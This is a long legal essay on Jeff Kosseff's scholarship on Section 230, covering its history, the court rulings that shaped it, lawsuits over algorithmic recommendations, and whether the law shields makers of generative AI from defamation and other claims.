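# Jeff Kosseff on Section 230, Online Speech and Liability for Generative AI

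## Who is Jeff Kosseff, and what does he say Section 230 was for?

Jeff Kosseff is an American legal scholar and former newspaper reporter who writes about internet law and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He is best known for his work on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what other people post there. He wrote the standard history of what Congress enacted and why. For more than two decades the statute mattered mainly to message boards, review sites and social networks, but it now also matters to the makers of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video at a user's request. Such software sometimes makes up damaging falsehoods about real people, and whether those people can sue the company behind it depends partly on the 1996 law and its purpose.

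### Career and books

Kosseff joined *The Oregonian*, a Portland daily, in 2001. He covered technology and telecommunications, moved to its Washington bureau, won a George Polk Award for national reporting and was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. He studied law at Georgetown while still working as a journalist. He told FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, that he had relied on the First Amendment to get information and to keep the people he wrote about from suing him. He clerked for two federal judges, Leonie Brinkema, a trial judge in Virginia, and Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, and practiced at the Washington firm Covington & Burling. From 2015 to 2026 he taught cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy. According to the University of Minnesota Law School's profile *Jeff Kosseff*, he is now the Silha Professor of Media Ethics and Law there and directs the Silha Center,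 which researches media law and ethics and files briefs in press-freedom cases.

Kosseff came to Section 230 late and by accident. As a reporter, he covered Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who co-wrote it, almost daily for about five years, and he told ProPublica that Wyden never brought it up. Later, as a lawyer, he represented local news outlets whose readers left comments online. When someone demanded that an outlet remove a comment, he sent a one-page letter citing Section 230, and that ended the complaint.

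That curiosity led to *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019), a history of the statute in which Kosseff argues that it is imperfect but necessary for free speech and innovation. His next book, *The United States of Anonymous* (2022), traces the American tradition of anonymous speech. He told Nick Gillespie for *In Defense of Online Anonymity* that anonymity is generally a good thing but is getting harder to maintain. *Liar in a Crowded Theater* (2023) defends the First Amendment's protection for false speech. *The Future of Free Speech* (2026), written with Jacob Mchangama, is about what the two call a global "free speech recession" in Reason's *The Global War on Free Speech*. They prefer counter-speech and transparency to censorship.

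### The text of the law

In the U.S. Code, Section 230 is titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its core is a single sentence, subsection (c)(1): "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..."

An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service, system or software provider that gives multiple users access to a server, including websites, social networks and internet providers. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. One company can be both. When readers comment under a newspaper's article, the newspaper's website is an interactive computer service, and (c)(1) protects the newspaper from a suit over the comments. The newspaper is the information content provider for the article itself, so a person whom the article defames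 (harms with a false statement of fact) can still sue it. Because the definition includes the words "in part", a service that helps develop a user's post can lose its protection for that post even if it didn't write all of it.

Under subsection (c)(2), a service is not liable for removing or restricting, in good faith, material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It is also not liable for giving others the tools to filter such material.

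Federal prosecutors can enforce every federal criminal statute against an online service despite Section 230, which also leaves intellectual property and communications privacy law unchanged. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, which lets victims bring certain civil claims and lets states prosecute conduct that would also violate federal law. Otherwise, Section 230 overrides any state law inconsistent with it, including state criminal law.

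### The cases behind it

Kosseff starts the story of Section 230 with a bookseller named Eleazar Smith, whose case he recounted to Adi Robertson of The Verge for *Why the internet's most important law exists* (2019). In the 1950s, a Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to have obscene material in a store, whether or not the owner had read it, and Smith got 30 days in jail over an erotic book. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959). The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but Justice William Brennan reasoned that a seller who risks jail for unread books will stock only the books he has inspected, and the public will lose lawful books as well as unlawful ones.

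In *Testimony of Jeff Kosseff* (2020), Kosseff summarized this history for a Senate subcommittee and described the rule that lower courts went on to adopt. A distributor, such as a bookshop or newsstand, is liable for other people's content only if it knew or had reason to know that the content was illegal. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is as liable as the author.

Online services fitted neither category well. CompuServe, an early dial-up service, carried a newsletter from an outside supplier, and the newsletter's target sued CompuServe for defamation. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge likened the company to an electronic library and treated it as a distributor. CompuServe won because nobody had shown that it knew or should have known about the statements. Its rival Prodigy marketed itself as family-friendly and used contract moderators and detailed rules of conduct. An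 anonymous user on a Prodigy financial board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995, a New York trial judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher because it controlled what users posted, and was therefore liable for the accusation whether or not it knew about it.

Under the two rulings, a service that let everything through would be liable only for posts it knew or should have known about, but one that deleted pornography and abuse would be liable for every defamatory post it missed, because deleting some posts made it the publisher of the rest. The ruling against Prodigy bound no other court, but it made moderating nothing look like the safest policy. Kosseff thinks the judge got the law wrong, since every distributor exercises some editorial control. For example, a bookshop can refuse to stock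 a book, and CompuServe could have declined to carry the newsletter. He also points out that the distributor rule itself discourages moderation, because a moderator who reads a post gives the company knowledge of it.

Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Wyden, then a Democratic member of the House, introduced their answer on June 30, 1995. The Senate had just added the Communications Decency Act to its overhaul of telecommunications law. The act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Cox and Wyden wanted to leave decisions about such material to online services and parents. The House added their proposal to its own version of the overhaul by 420 votes to 4, and the final law of 1996 contained both measures. The Supreme Court struck down the Senate's indecency provisions a year later. Cox and Wyden's measure, Section 230, survived because the civil liberties groups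 that sued had deliberately left it out of their challenge.

Courts still had to decide how much the 26 words protected. They could have meant only that every online service was now a distributor, liable for illegal content once it knew about it. Kenneth Zeran sued America Online after someone posted his name and phone number there in tasteless advertisements about the Oklahoma City bombing, less than a week after it happened. He received constant threats and had to take psychiatric medication. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for the company. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that distributor liability is a subset of publisher liability, so a law that forbids publisher liability forbids distributor liability too. He also reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, a service would have to investigate each one and make a quick legal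 judgment, and with so many postings it would tend to delete them instead. Judges across the country adopted this reading, so a service is not liable to the victim for leaving up a post, even if it knows the post is defamatory.

Kosseff acknowledges the harm that Section 230 has allowed. He told the senators about a man whose former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr, in advertisements that invited strangers to act out rape fantasies. About 1,100 men responded, and many turned up at his home and workplace. He contacted the app about 100 times and got only an automated reply, and the courts dismissed his claims under Section 230. A victim can in principle sue the person who wrote the post, but Kosseff concedes that this is often impractical because the victim cannot find the author or fears retaliation. He also says that many of the defamation suits that courts dismiss under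 Section 230 would have failed anyway, for instance because the statement was an opinion, or because a public figure could not prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is a fair reason not to count every dismissed suit as a lost remedy, but it has little bearing on the Grindr case, because the man had brought claims such as negligence and defective design, and the court never considered their merits.

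### What Congress wanted

Kosseff's *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (2023) is an invited reply in the *Boston University Law Review* to the law professor Danielle Citron. His answer to the title question is that it "depends on the moment in time".

The bill as introduced was clearly meant to undo the Prodigy ruling and to bar the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, from regulating the internet. Cox told the House that he did not want a "Federal Computer Commission" with an army of bureaucrats. Congress held no hearing on the bill, and the floor debate fills less than four pages of the record.

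The text then went to a conference committee, which reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill. The original sentence had covered information from "an" information content provider. The committee changed "an" to "another", which made clear that no service gets immunity for its own content. It also put the protections for hosting and for removal under separate headings. It deleted the ban on FCC regulation without recording a reason, and added a sentence barring any lawsuit under state or local law that is inconsistent with the section. These changes turned a bill aimed largely at regulators into one aimed at lawsuits. The 214-page conference report has three paragraphs on the section.

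Here Kosseff revises his own earlier account. In 2020 he told the senators that the provision appeared in the final law "largely as Cox and Wyden proposed it". By 2023 he thought that the committee's small edits "fundamentally changed the meaning of the statute". The second view is the better one, given what the committee deleted and added. He argues that every version still had two purposes: to give services the freedom to moderate, and to promote speech and innovation by helping those services flourish.

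Some popular accounts of the law don't fit this record. The least accurate is the claim that Congress protected online services on condition that they stay neutral, or that a service must choose between being a "platform" and being a "publisher". Kosseff had already disputed it in *Correcting a Persistent Myth About the Law that Created the Internet* (2019). He interviewed Cox, Wyden and most of the lobbyists involved, and told Robertson that none of them recalled any such intent. They wanted services to make judgments about content without the legal risk Prodigy faced. Kosseff has met many lawyers who, because of this myth, wrongly advise websites that moderating content will forfeit their protection.

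Kosseff's chronology mostly contradicts the view that Congress gave online services immunity in return for the Senate's indecency rules. House members voted for the Cox-Wyden text as an alternative to the Senate's approach, and the two measures were combined only in conference, as a compromise. Those who see a bargain argue that the immunity should have fallen when the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules. Cox calls this account revisionism in *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020), an essay published by Above the Law.

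A third account, from Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against online abuse, has more support. She describes Section 230 in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* as a "Good Samaritan" law, meant to reward services that try to keep harmful material out. The heading of subsection (c) uses that phrase, and Cox and Wyden did set out to undo the Prodigy ruling. But (c)(1) as enacted doesn't require effort or good faith, and that language appears only in (c)(2).

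Citron wants immunity to depend on effort again. *How to Fix Section 230* (2023) proposes denying it to sites that deliberately solicit or keep online stalking, harassment or intimate privacy violations. Other services, when sued by victims of such abuse, would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps specified by Congress. Kosseff finds this compatible with the freedom to moderate, but he cannot tell whether it fits the second purpose, because so much would depend on the regulators who filled in the details. He worries that large companies would help shape rules that only they could meet.

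### How well the history holds up

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein observes in *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* that scholars who debate how to read the law often focus on how much immunity is good policy. He names Kosseff's historical work as a notable exception and relies on it throughout. The disagreements are mostly about how much the history can prove.

One criticism of Kosseff's book concerns its title, *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*. Asked whether the statute created the modern internet, Cox told FIRE that it was "a foundational legal underpinning" but that he and Wyden had invented nothing. Kosseff would agree, since he says that the technology is much older and that his claim concerns the legal basis for businesses built on what users post. Even that claim is open to challenge. Courts had been narrowing the liability of publishers and distributors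 for decades, *Cubby* was a further step, and judges might have reached a similar rule without Congress. Kosseff replies that nobody knows, because Congress passed the statute before courts had worked out how the bookseller cases apply online. Even if every court had rejected the Prodigy ruling, services would have faced the distributor rule, and anyone who disliked a post could have forced the service to either delete it or defend it in court. A review site like Yelp would have struggled under that rule, and on this point Kosseff's case for the law's importance is strong.

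The harder dispute is over *Zeran*. Adam Candeub, a law professor who served in the first Trump administration, argues in *Returning the Communications Decency Act to Its Text and Purpose* (2022) that courts departed from the wording and common-law roots of (c)(1) when they read it as absolute immunity. Defamation law had long held publishers and distributors to different standards, and Congress wrote only "publisher or speaker" in (c)(1).

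Kosseff's evidence that Congress did intend the broad reading mostly comes from after the law was passed. A House committee endorsed *Zeran* in a 2002 report, Cox and Wyden told Kosseff that they agreed with it, and they defended broad readings again in a 2023 brief to the Supreme Court. But a committee report written six years later cannot show what members understood in 1996, and Kosseff doubts that most of them knew about the provision. The best evidence from the time is the sentence on lawsuits that the conference committee added, but it bars only suits "inconsistent with this section" and so does not change the section's scope. The record therefore rules out the neutrality story but does not settle whether a service should be liable for a post it knows to be defamatory.

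Kosseff told the senators that another judge might well have read Section 230 more narrowly, and he told Robertson that a Florida court might have done so. That court heard the second case ever decided under the law, in which a mother sued America Online because someone had used its chat rooms to market pornographic videos of her 11-year-old son. Kosseff thinks that if the Florida court had ruled first, there was "a really good chance" that American law would now require services to take down potentially illegal content once they know about it, or face liability.

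## Does Section 230 cover what an algorithm recommends or an AI system writes?

*Zeran* and the cases that followed it concerned services that left harmful posts up. Large services now also choose which posts each user sees, and plaintiffs have begun to sue over those choices.

### Recommendations

*Gonzalez v. Google* brought that dispute to the Supreme Court. ISIS gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, in Paris in November 2015, and her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, under the Anti-Terrorism Act. According to National Law Review's *The Nine Greatest Experts on the Internet, NOT!*, the family alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS and that YouTube's algorithm had suggested ISIS recruitment videos to visitors. The trial court dismissed the suit under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the revenue claims but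 barred most of the others. The family then asked the Supreme Court whether Section 230 protects a service when it makes targeted recommendations, or only when it does a publisher's traditional work of deciding what to display or withdraw.

The Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* in May 2023 without ruling on whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Its unsigned opinion is three pages long, according to Inside Class Actions' *The U.S. Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). On the same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices rejected a similar claim over another ISIS attack because hosting and recommending ISIS material did not by itself amount to aiding the attack. The Gonzalez family's lawyers had conceded that their allegations were materially identical to those in *Taamneh*, so most of their complaint would fail however the Court interpreted Section 230.

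Kosseff was not surprised, and told FIRE in January 2024 that anyone listening to the oral argument could hear the justices realize they shouldn't have taken the case. The family wanted Section 230 not to cover content that a service's algorithms amplify, and the justices kept asking where to draw the line. Kosseff thought there was no good answer, because online services use algorithms to present everything, and algorithms are not "magical unicorn dust". He couldn't quite follow the family's lawyers when they talked about thumbnails, the small preview images on YouTube. Justice Elena Kagan said the nine justices were not the greatest experts on the internet, and suggested that Congress should deal with the issue.

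His objection works well against a rule that any use of an algorithm forfeits protection, but less well against a rule limited to material that a service pushes at someone who never asked for it. The Third Circuit Court of Appeals adopted something close to the narrower rule in *Anderson v. TikTok* in August 2024. TikTok's "For You" page had shown a ten-year-old, Nylah Anderson, a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Nylah tried it and died. Earlier that summer the Supreme Court had said that a platform is expressing itself when it curates other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's own speech, not information provided by another. It added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

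Kosseff's history of the statute gives grounds to doubt this reasoning, though that is an inference from his work, not his comment on the case. Prodigy became liable for a user's post because it exercised editorial control, and Cox and Wyden wrote their bill to undo that result. After *Anderson*, a service can again be liable in connection with a user's post because it selected the post. The best reply is that TikTok, not the uploader, sent the video to a ten-year-old. But the video was dangerous because of its content, which TikTok did not help make.

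A New York appeals court declined to follow *Anderson* in July 2025. In *Patterson v. Meta*, survivors of a racist attack at a Buffalo supermarket and relatives of people murdered there argued that social media algorithms had radicalized the gunman. The court dismissed the claims by three votes to two. The majority thought that Section 230 covered the recommendations and that, if they were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them anyway. The case was still pending in August 2026, when TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, filed a brief.

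Other plaintiffs avoid the question of who spoke by suing over a product's design. Kosseff told FIRE that the biggest developments in Section 230 were happening in these cases. In one, families sued Snapchat over a filter that printed a user's speed on a photo, which teenagers had treated as a reason to drive faster. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the danger came from the filter and not from anything a user had said. Another case was brought by families whose children had died after allegedly buying fentanyl-laced drugs through the app, and a California trial court let most of their claims proceed. Kosseff said that the plaintiffs would still have a hard time proving their claims. He also thought that such rulings might help Section 230 survive, because protecting speed filters would give the law's critics another example of why it was "the worst law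 ever".

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit went further, in litigation that includes thousands of suits against social media companies. It held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. If a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case, a defendant with immunity from suit can usually appeal at once, while a defendant with an ordinary defense generally has to go through discovery and perhaps a trial first. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the law's main value lies in getting bogus cases dismissed as early as possible. Kosseff's defense of the law depends on the same point. His one-page letters worked because a lawsuit would have ended quickly, and a small website can go under from the cost of a case it would eventually win. Judges can still dismiss weak claims early, but under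 the ruling a mistaken refusal to dismiss costs the defendant much more.

Jess Miers, a University of Akron law professor who has long defended Section 230, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that "the spirit of Section 230 is dead" because the law was supposed to be a guarantee for anyone who hosts or works with other people's content.

### What Kosseff has said about generated text

All the content in the recommendation cases came from other people's posts, whereas a chatbot's answer may have no earlier author. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised this difference during the *Gonzalez* argument. He suggested that AI goes beyond selecting or digesting content when it writes poetry or polemics, and that Section 230 would not protect the result. His remark was an aside, and the Court's opinion didn't address it.

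Kosseff discussed this on November 14, 2023, in the Technology Policy Institute's *Freedom of Speech in the Digital Age with Professor Jeff Kosseff*, a podcast interview about his book on false speech. When the hosts asked about AI and the First Amendment, he said that AI raised "much more interesting Section 230 issues", and gave the example of a platform that uses AI to take content from somewhere else and reformulate it. He said "we don't have much guidance" on the extent, "if any", to which Section 230 would protect the platform, but he expected guidance to come.

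This hedge leaves open whether the law covers AI output. Kosseff addressed the case where a third party supplies the substance and the machine supplies the wording, but not the case where a system makes up an accusation. Two months later, his interview with FIRE focused on recommendations and product design. The publisher's summary of *The Future of Free Speech*, printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Jacob Mchangama & Jeff Kosseff Guest-Blogging About "The Future of Free Speech"* (2026), describes a different concern, that AI systems remove speech on a scale no earlier censor could manage.

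Kosseff's reading of the statute's history implies that Section 230 should not protect a hallucination, meaning a falsehood that an AI system makes up and presents as fact. He reads the conference committee's change of "an" to "another" to mean that a service gets no immunity for its own content. If a company's system composes a false accusation that nobody else has made, it is hard to see who else could have provided it. The conclusion about hallucinations is an inference from his reading, and he may see complications that the history does not show.

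### The two tests

Courts usually break the 26 words into three parts, following the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). A defendant has to satisfy all of them:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The plaintiff's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Another information content provider supplied that information.

Chatbot makers probably meet the first requirement, which is to provide an interactive computer service. The statute's definition includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and millions of people reach a chatbot through the company's servers. A defamation suit meets the publishing requirement because defamation involves communicating the statement to someone. A suit over a dangerous design may not meet it, which is why Section 230 did not bar the speed-filter case. Most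 of the argument about AI is therefore over who supplied the information.

Often more than one party helps create the content, and courts then look for a material contribution. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and built profiles from the answers. It also had a blank box for additional comments. Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that the Ninth Circuit withheld protection from the required questions because they helped make the profiles discriminatory. The court kept protection for the blank box, where the site neither told users what to write nor encouraged anything illegal.

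To apply the test, a court identifies what makes the content unlawful and then decides who is responsible for that feature, disregarding help with anything else. In an example from the *Roommates.com* judges, a website that corrects the spelling in a user's message or trims it for length keeps its protection even if the message is defamatory, but a website that deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art has created the defamation itself.

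### One false accusation in four versions

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that Anna Holt, a dentist, bills insurers for fillings she never did. The accusation is false, and Holt sues the chatbot's operator for defamation.

Perhaps a former patient made the accusation on a web page, and the chatbot quoted the page and linked to it. Section 230 should protect the company here because the patient supplied the information and the company only retrieved it, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract under a link. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar who has written at length on libel by AI, similarly distinguished, in an interview with Gizmodo Australia, between a program that quotes a website in answer to a query and one that generates new strings of words. *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Chinmayi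 Sharma of Fordham Law School, who expects immunity often to survive when AI extracts quotations and snippets, but thinks a personalized answer looks "far more like authored speech".

Few chatbots only quote, however. Suppose the web page reported that the state dental board had investigated Holt for false billing and cleared her, and the chatbot's summary mentioned the investigation but left out the result. This is the reformulated content that Kosseff asked about. The facts came from someone else, but the omission caused the harm, so the summary resembles the message with its "not" removed. Courts had also given a little more guidance than his remark suggests. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), which involved a company that turned public court records into background reports, Villanueva notes that the Fourth Circuit refused to apply Section 230 where the company's own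 processing had allegedly produced the inaccuracies. Holt would have a much weaker argument against an accurate paraphrase, since the chatbot would have changed the words but kept the accusation.

In another version, nobody has ever accused Holt of anything. A user asks whether she is a good dentist, and the chatbot makes up the billing fraud. Its training text may well include her name and many reports of fraudulent dentists, but not this accusation, and the user didn't suggest it. The false link between Holt and the fraud makes the answer defamatory, and the company's system supplied that link. The company therefore fails the requirement that another provider supplied the information, and there's hardly any need for the material contribution test.

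Finally, a user might supply the lie himself by telling the chatbot to write an angry review saying that Holt charged his insurer for three fillings she never did. The chatbot chooses nearly every word, but the defamatory claim comes from the user. The company has a good case under *Roommates.com* because the chatbot's wording isn't what makes the claim false. Its case is weaker if the chatbot adds a made-up detail, such as a string of other patients with the same complaint. If the user asked only for "a harsh review" and the chatbot added the accusation of fraud, the system is again the source of the lie. The answer can depend on how specific the request was, so a court would need the record of the conversation.

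### The argument over current law

Cox reads Section 230 more strictly than these tests require. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) reprints his 2023 statement to The Washington Post that Section 230 "will not be a defense" in legal challenges to content that ChatGPT created. He said that a protected service must not have contributed to the content's creation or development. Taken literally, that would remove protection even from the review that the user dictated, because the chatbot contributed to the writing. Courts have not read the statute so literally in the past, and under *Roommates.com* a service loses protection only if it contributed to what makes the content illegal.

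Wyden agrees with Cox about chatbots. When users of the social network X were prompting Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, Wyden said that Section 230 did not protect such systems, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*. Like their support for *Zeran*, the two men's opinion came long after 1996, so it cannot show what Congress thought about machines that hardly anyone then imagined. The word "another" in the statute is better evidence for their position.

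Volokh also points out that if a chatbot makes up an accusation about Holt and Section 230 protects its maker, she has no recourse "against anyone". When someone defames her on Facebook, she can't sue Facebook, but she can still sue the person who wrote the post. The chatbot itself probably doesn't count as the other information content provider, because the statute limits that term to a "person or entity" and the chatbot is software that a company owns and runs. Even if it qualified, Holt could not collect damages from it. Kosseff has conceded that suing the author is often impractical for victims of user posts, and Holt could not do so at all if a chatbot invented the accusation.

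Supporters of protection made their case most confidently in 2023. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, had argued that ChatGPT co-creates its answers and is therefore not protected by Section 230. Miers replied in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) that a chatbot does nothing until a user prompts it, and that it works from text other people wrote. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Nolan that AI companies could make a related argument. Courts have protected algorithms that handle all content neutrally, and a company could say that its model only processes what users type. Walke does not accept this argument because the code and the product still belong to the company.

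Miers has since changed her position. She told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions, and that developers at least partly create what the systems write, so Section 230 does not protect them. She still thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them.

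Masnick's argument from the same period is more about blame than about the statute. In Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT 'Hallucination'* (2023), he warns that if a company is liable for whatever its chatbot writes, people could ask it to fabricate a story about them and then sue. This is a real problem, but the material contribution test mostly handles it, because someone who dictates a lie has supplied the lie. The warning doesn't apply to someone like Holt, whom the chatbot accused without any prompting. Masnick also points out that in the lawsuit he was discussing, only one person saw the false statement, and that person knew it was false. That is a good defense under defamation law, but it has nothing to do with Section 230.

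Kosseff's history could support a better argument for protection, although he has not made it. An AI company cannot read every answer before its system gives it, just as the bookseller Eleazar Smith could not read every book in his shop. The company might respond to liability by making the system refuse to discuss real people. But other people had written the books Smith sold. The analogy therefore suits the chatbot that quotes a patient's web page, but not one that is the only source of the accusation. Cox, Wyden and Volokh have the stronger argument about whether the law now covers invented falsehoods, and Kosseff's "if any" is still the right degree of caution about paraphrase.

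### What courts have decided

Courts have said very little about whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, and Nolan found no ruling on the question by October 2025. In February 2026, Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* observed that third parties had generated the speech in all the cases where courts had expanded the law. That April, Villanueva found no clear rule for platforms that answer users with their own AI, as X does with Grok. When a user posts a fake war video on X, Section 230 protects X as the host. If another user asks Grok whether the video is real and Grok wrongly says yes, that answer is separate information that X would have to defend on its own.

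The best-known early cases did not settle whether Section 230 covers what an AI system writes. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* on defamation grounds (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). When a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, the company had not raised Section 230 in the case by October 2025. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the case against the company, told Nolan that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defense probably doesn't work for chatbots. He may be right, but a company might also hold the argument back to avoid being the first to lose it and setting a precedent for the whole industry.

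A suit over Grok's images could lead a court to decide whether Section 230 covers what an AI system produces. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, reported in March that three teenagers from Tennessee had sued xAI in a California federal court, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. If xAI raises Section 230, it can argue that users supplied both the photographs and the instructions. In that respect the case resembles the dictated review, but the man who dictated the review had already supplied the false fact that made it defamatory. An ordinary photograph of a teenager is lawful, and the sexual image did not exist until Grok produced it.

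## Should Congress exclude AI from Section 230?

Congress could amend Section 230 to exclude generative AI before the courts decide whether the law covers it. Senators first proposed this in 2023. Kosseff's "A User's Guide to Section 230," published in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2022, also serves as a guide for legislators considering amendments. He had also testified before Congress, most fully in July 2020, when he offered a Senate subcommittee principles for judging any change to the law.

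### Kosseff's advice to lawmakers

Kosseff told the senators that he had not come to argue for or against any bill. According to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The PACT Act and Section 230* (2023), he routinely reminds technology companies that Section 230 "is not set in stone" and that Congress can repeal it as easily as it passed it.

Kosseff wanted lawmakers to check first that Section 230 is what blocks a victim's claim. If no law makes the harmful content illegal, the victim has no claim to block, and amending Section 230 will not help. His example was a 2019 *New York Times* headline that blamed Section 230 for hate speech online. The paper later ran a correction because the First Amendment, not Section 230, protects hate speech, but a federal judge still cited the article that same month.

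He also warned that nobody can be sure what repeal would do, because the modern internet has never existed without Section 230. Judges might follow the Prodigy ruling, or they might apply the distributor rule, under which a service is liable for content it has "reason to know" is illegal. Few cases explain that phrase, and Kosseff thought a service might become liable merely because it knew its users sometimes defame people, even if it had never seen the defamatory post. Some services might then delete more posts, others might avoid reviewing them, and others might stop accepting them. He thought it conceivable that only the largest services would survive.

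The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Disrupting the Narrative* cites Kosseff's 2022 guide to support its prediction that removing Section 230 protection would probably reduce moderation. Kosseff's testimony was more cautious and presented this as only one of several possibilities. His position is easier to defend because a hobbyist's forum is unlikely to react in the same way as a company with a large legal department.

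The best evidence comes from the 2018 sex-trafficking amendment. Kosseff, a witness at the House Judiciary Committee's *Online Sex Trafficking and the Communications Decency Act* (2017) hearing, told senators in 2020 that Craigslist then closed its long-running personals section because it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". Lawful personal ads disappeared along with any unlawful ones.

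The amendment did address a real problem. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred trafficking victims from suing Backpage, a classified-advertising site, and a Senate investigation later found that the company knew traffickers were using it to sell children. Victims needed the amendment to sue, but prosecutors were able to shut the site down without it. The Justice Department seized Backpage a few days before the amendment became law, using the exception for federal crimes that Section 230 had always contained.

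### The changes he was willing to support

Kosseff was more receptive to narrow changes. The 2020 hearing was about the PACT Act, a bipartisan bill that would have required services to publish their moderation rules, report on how they applied them, and remove content that a court had found illegal. He praised its authors and agreed that services should take down such content. In his experience, victims of the worst defamation campaigns want the material gone more than they want damages. He asked for a safeguard against forged court orders, which people had already used to get material removed. He also suggested covering family court orders, because many victims of stalking and harassment cannot afford a full defamation case.

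Kosseff was open to letting states enforce federal law, and state laws that match it, but not to fifty different sets of rules. He was more doubtful about making immunity depend on political neutrality. He asked whether a service could block anything and still count as neutral, and pointed out that the First Amendment limits the government's power to attach speech conditions to benefits. He wanted Congress to set up a fact-finding commission before any overhaul, with members including victims' advocates, civil liberties groups, police and technology companies.

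Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, thought the PACT Act put too much of the burden on victims. He described a mother, Nicole, whose daughter had been abused and whose daughter's images had been shared 168,474 times. Under the bill, Nicole would have had to get a court order, find the images on Facebook herself, send the company a sworn statement, and return to court if it did nothing. His objection is convincing for obviously illegal images. Congress has since required services to remove intimate images at a victim's request, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The objection is weaker for defamation. A moderator who reads that a dentist billed for fillings he never did cannot tell whether the claim is true, so waiting for a court makes more sense.

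### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (S. 1993) in the U.S. Senate on June 14, 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release. The bill is barely two pages long and would add one exception and one definition to Section 230.

The exception would remove Section 230's limits on any civil claim or criminal charge against the provider of an interactive computer service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. Its definition of generative AI covers any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person supplies. Senator Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers and Deny AI Companies*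 that the bill would let people harmed by generative AI sue AI companies in state or federal court.

The bill would not have made anyone liable by itself, since a plaintiff would still have had to prove defamation or some other wrong. It would not have affected ordinary users, whom Section 230 also protects when they pass on what others wrote. It kept subsection (c)(2)(A), so services would still have been protected when they used AI to take down objectionable posts in good faith. But it would have removed the neighboring protection for companies that provide filtering tools, if those tools run on generative AI.

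S. 1993 was broad because of the words "involves" and "capable". It left out the material contribution test, so whether the AI had helped make the content unlawful would not have mattered. A system would also have counted as generative AI because of what it could do, even if it had only moved a comma in the case at hand.

### A review with a "polish" button

Suppose a former patient of Anna Holt, the dentist in the earlier example, falsely claims on a review site that she billed his insurer for three fillings he never had. Before posting, he clicks a "polish" button, and the site's built-in AI tool fixes his spelling and cuts a sentence about parking. Holt sues the site.

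Under current law, the site should win quickly. The patient supplied the accusation, and under *Roommates.com* a site can correct spelling without losing protection. Under S. 1993, Holt could argue that the site published output from its own AI system, so the conduct behind her claim "involves" generative AI. The site would reply that the relevant conduct was publishing a false accusation, and that the polishing did not make it false. That reading is sensible, but the bill doesn't require it, and a judge might want evidence of what the tool changed before deciding. The site might still win, since it had no reason to know that the review was false, but only after paying for the litigation that Section 230 is supposed to spare it.

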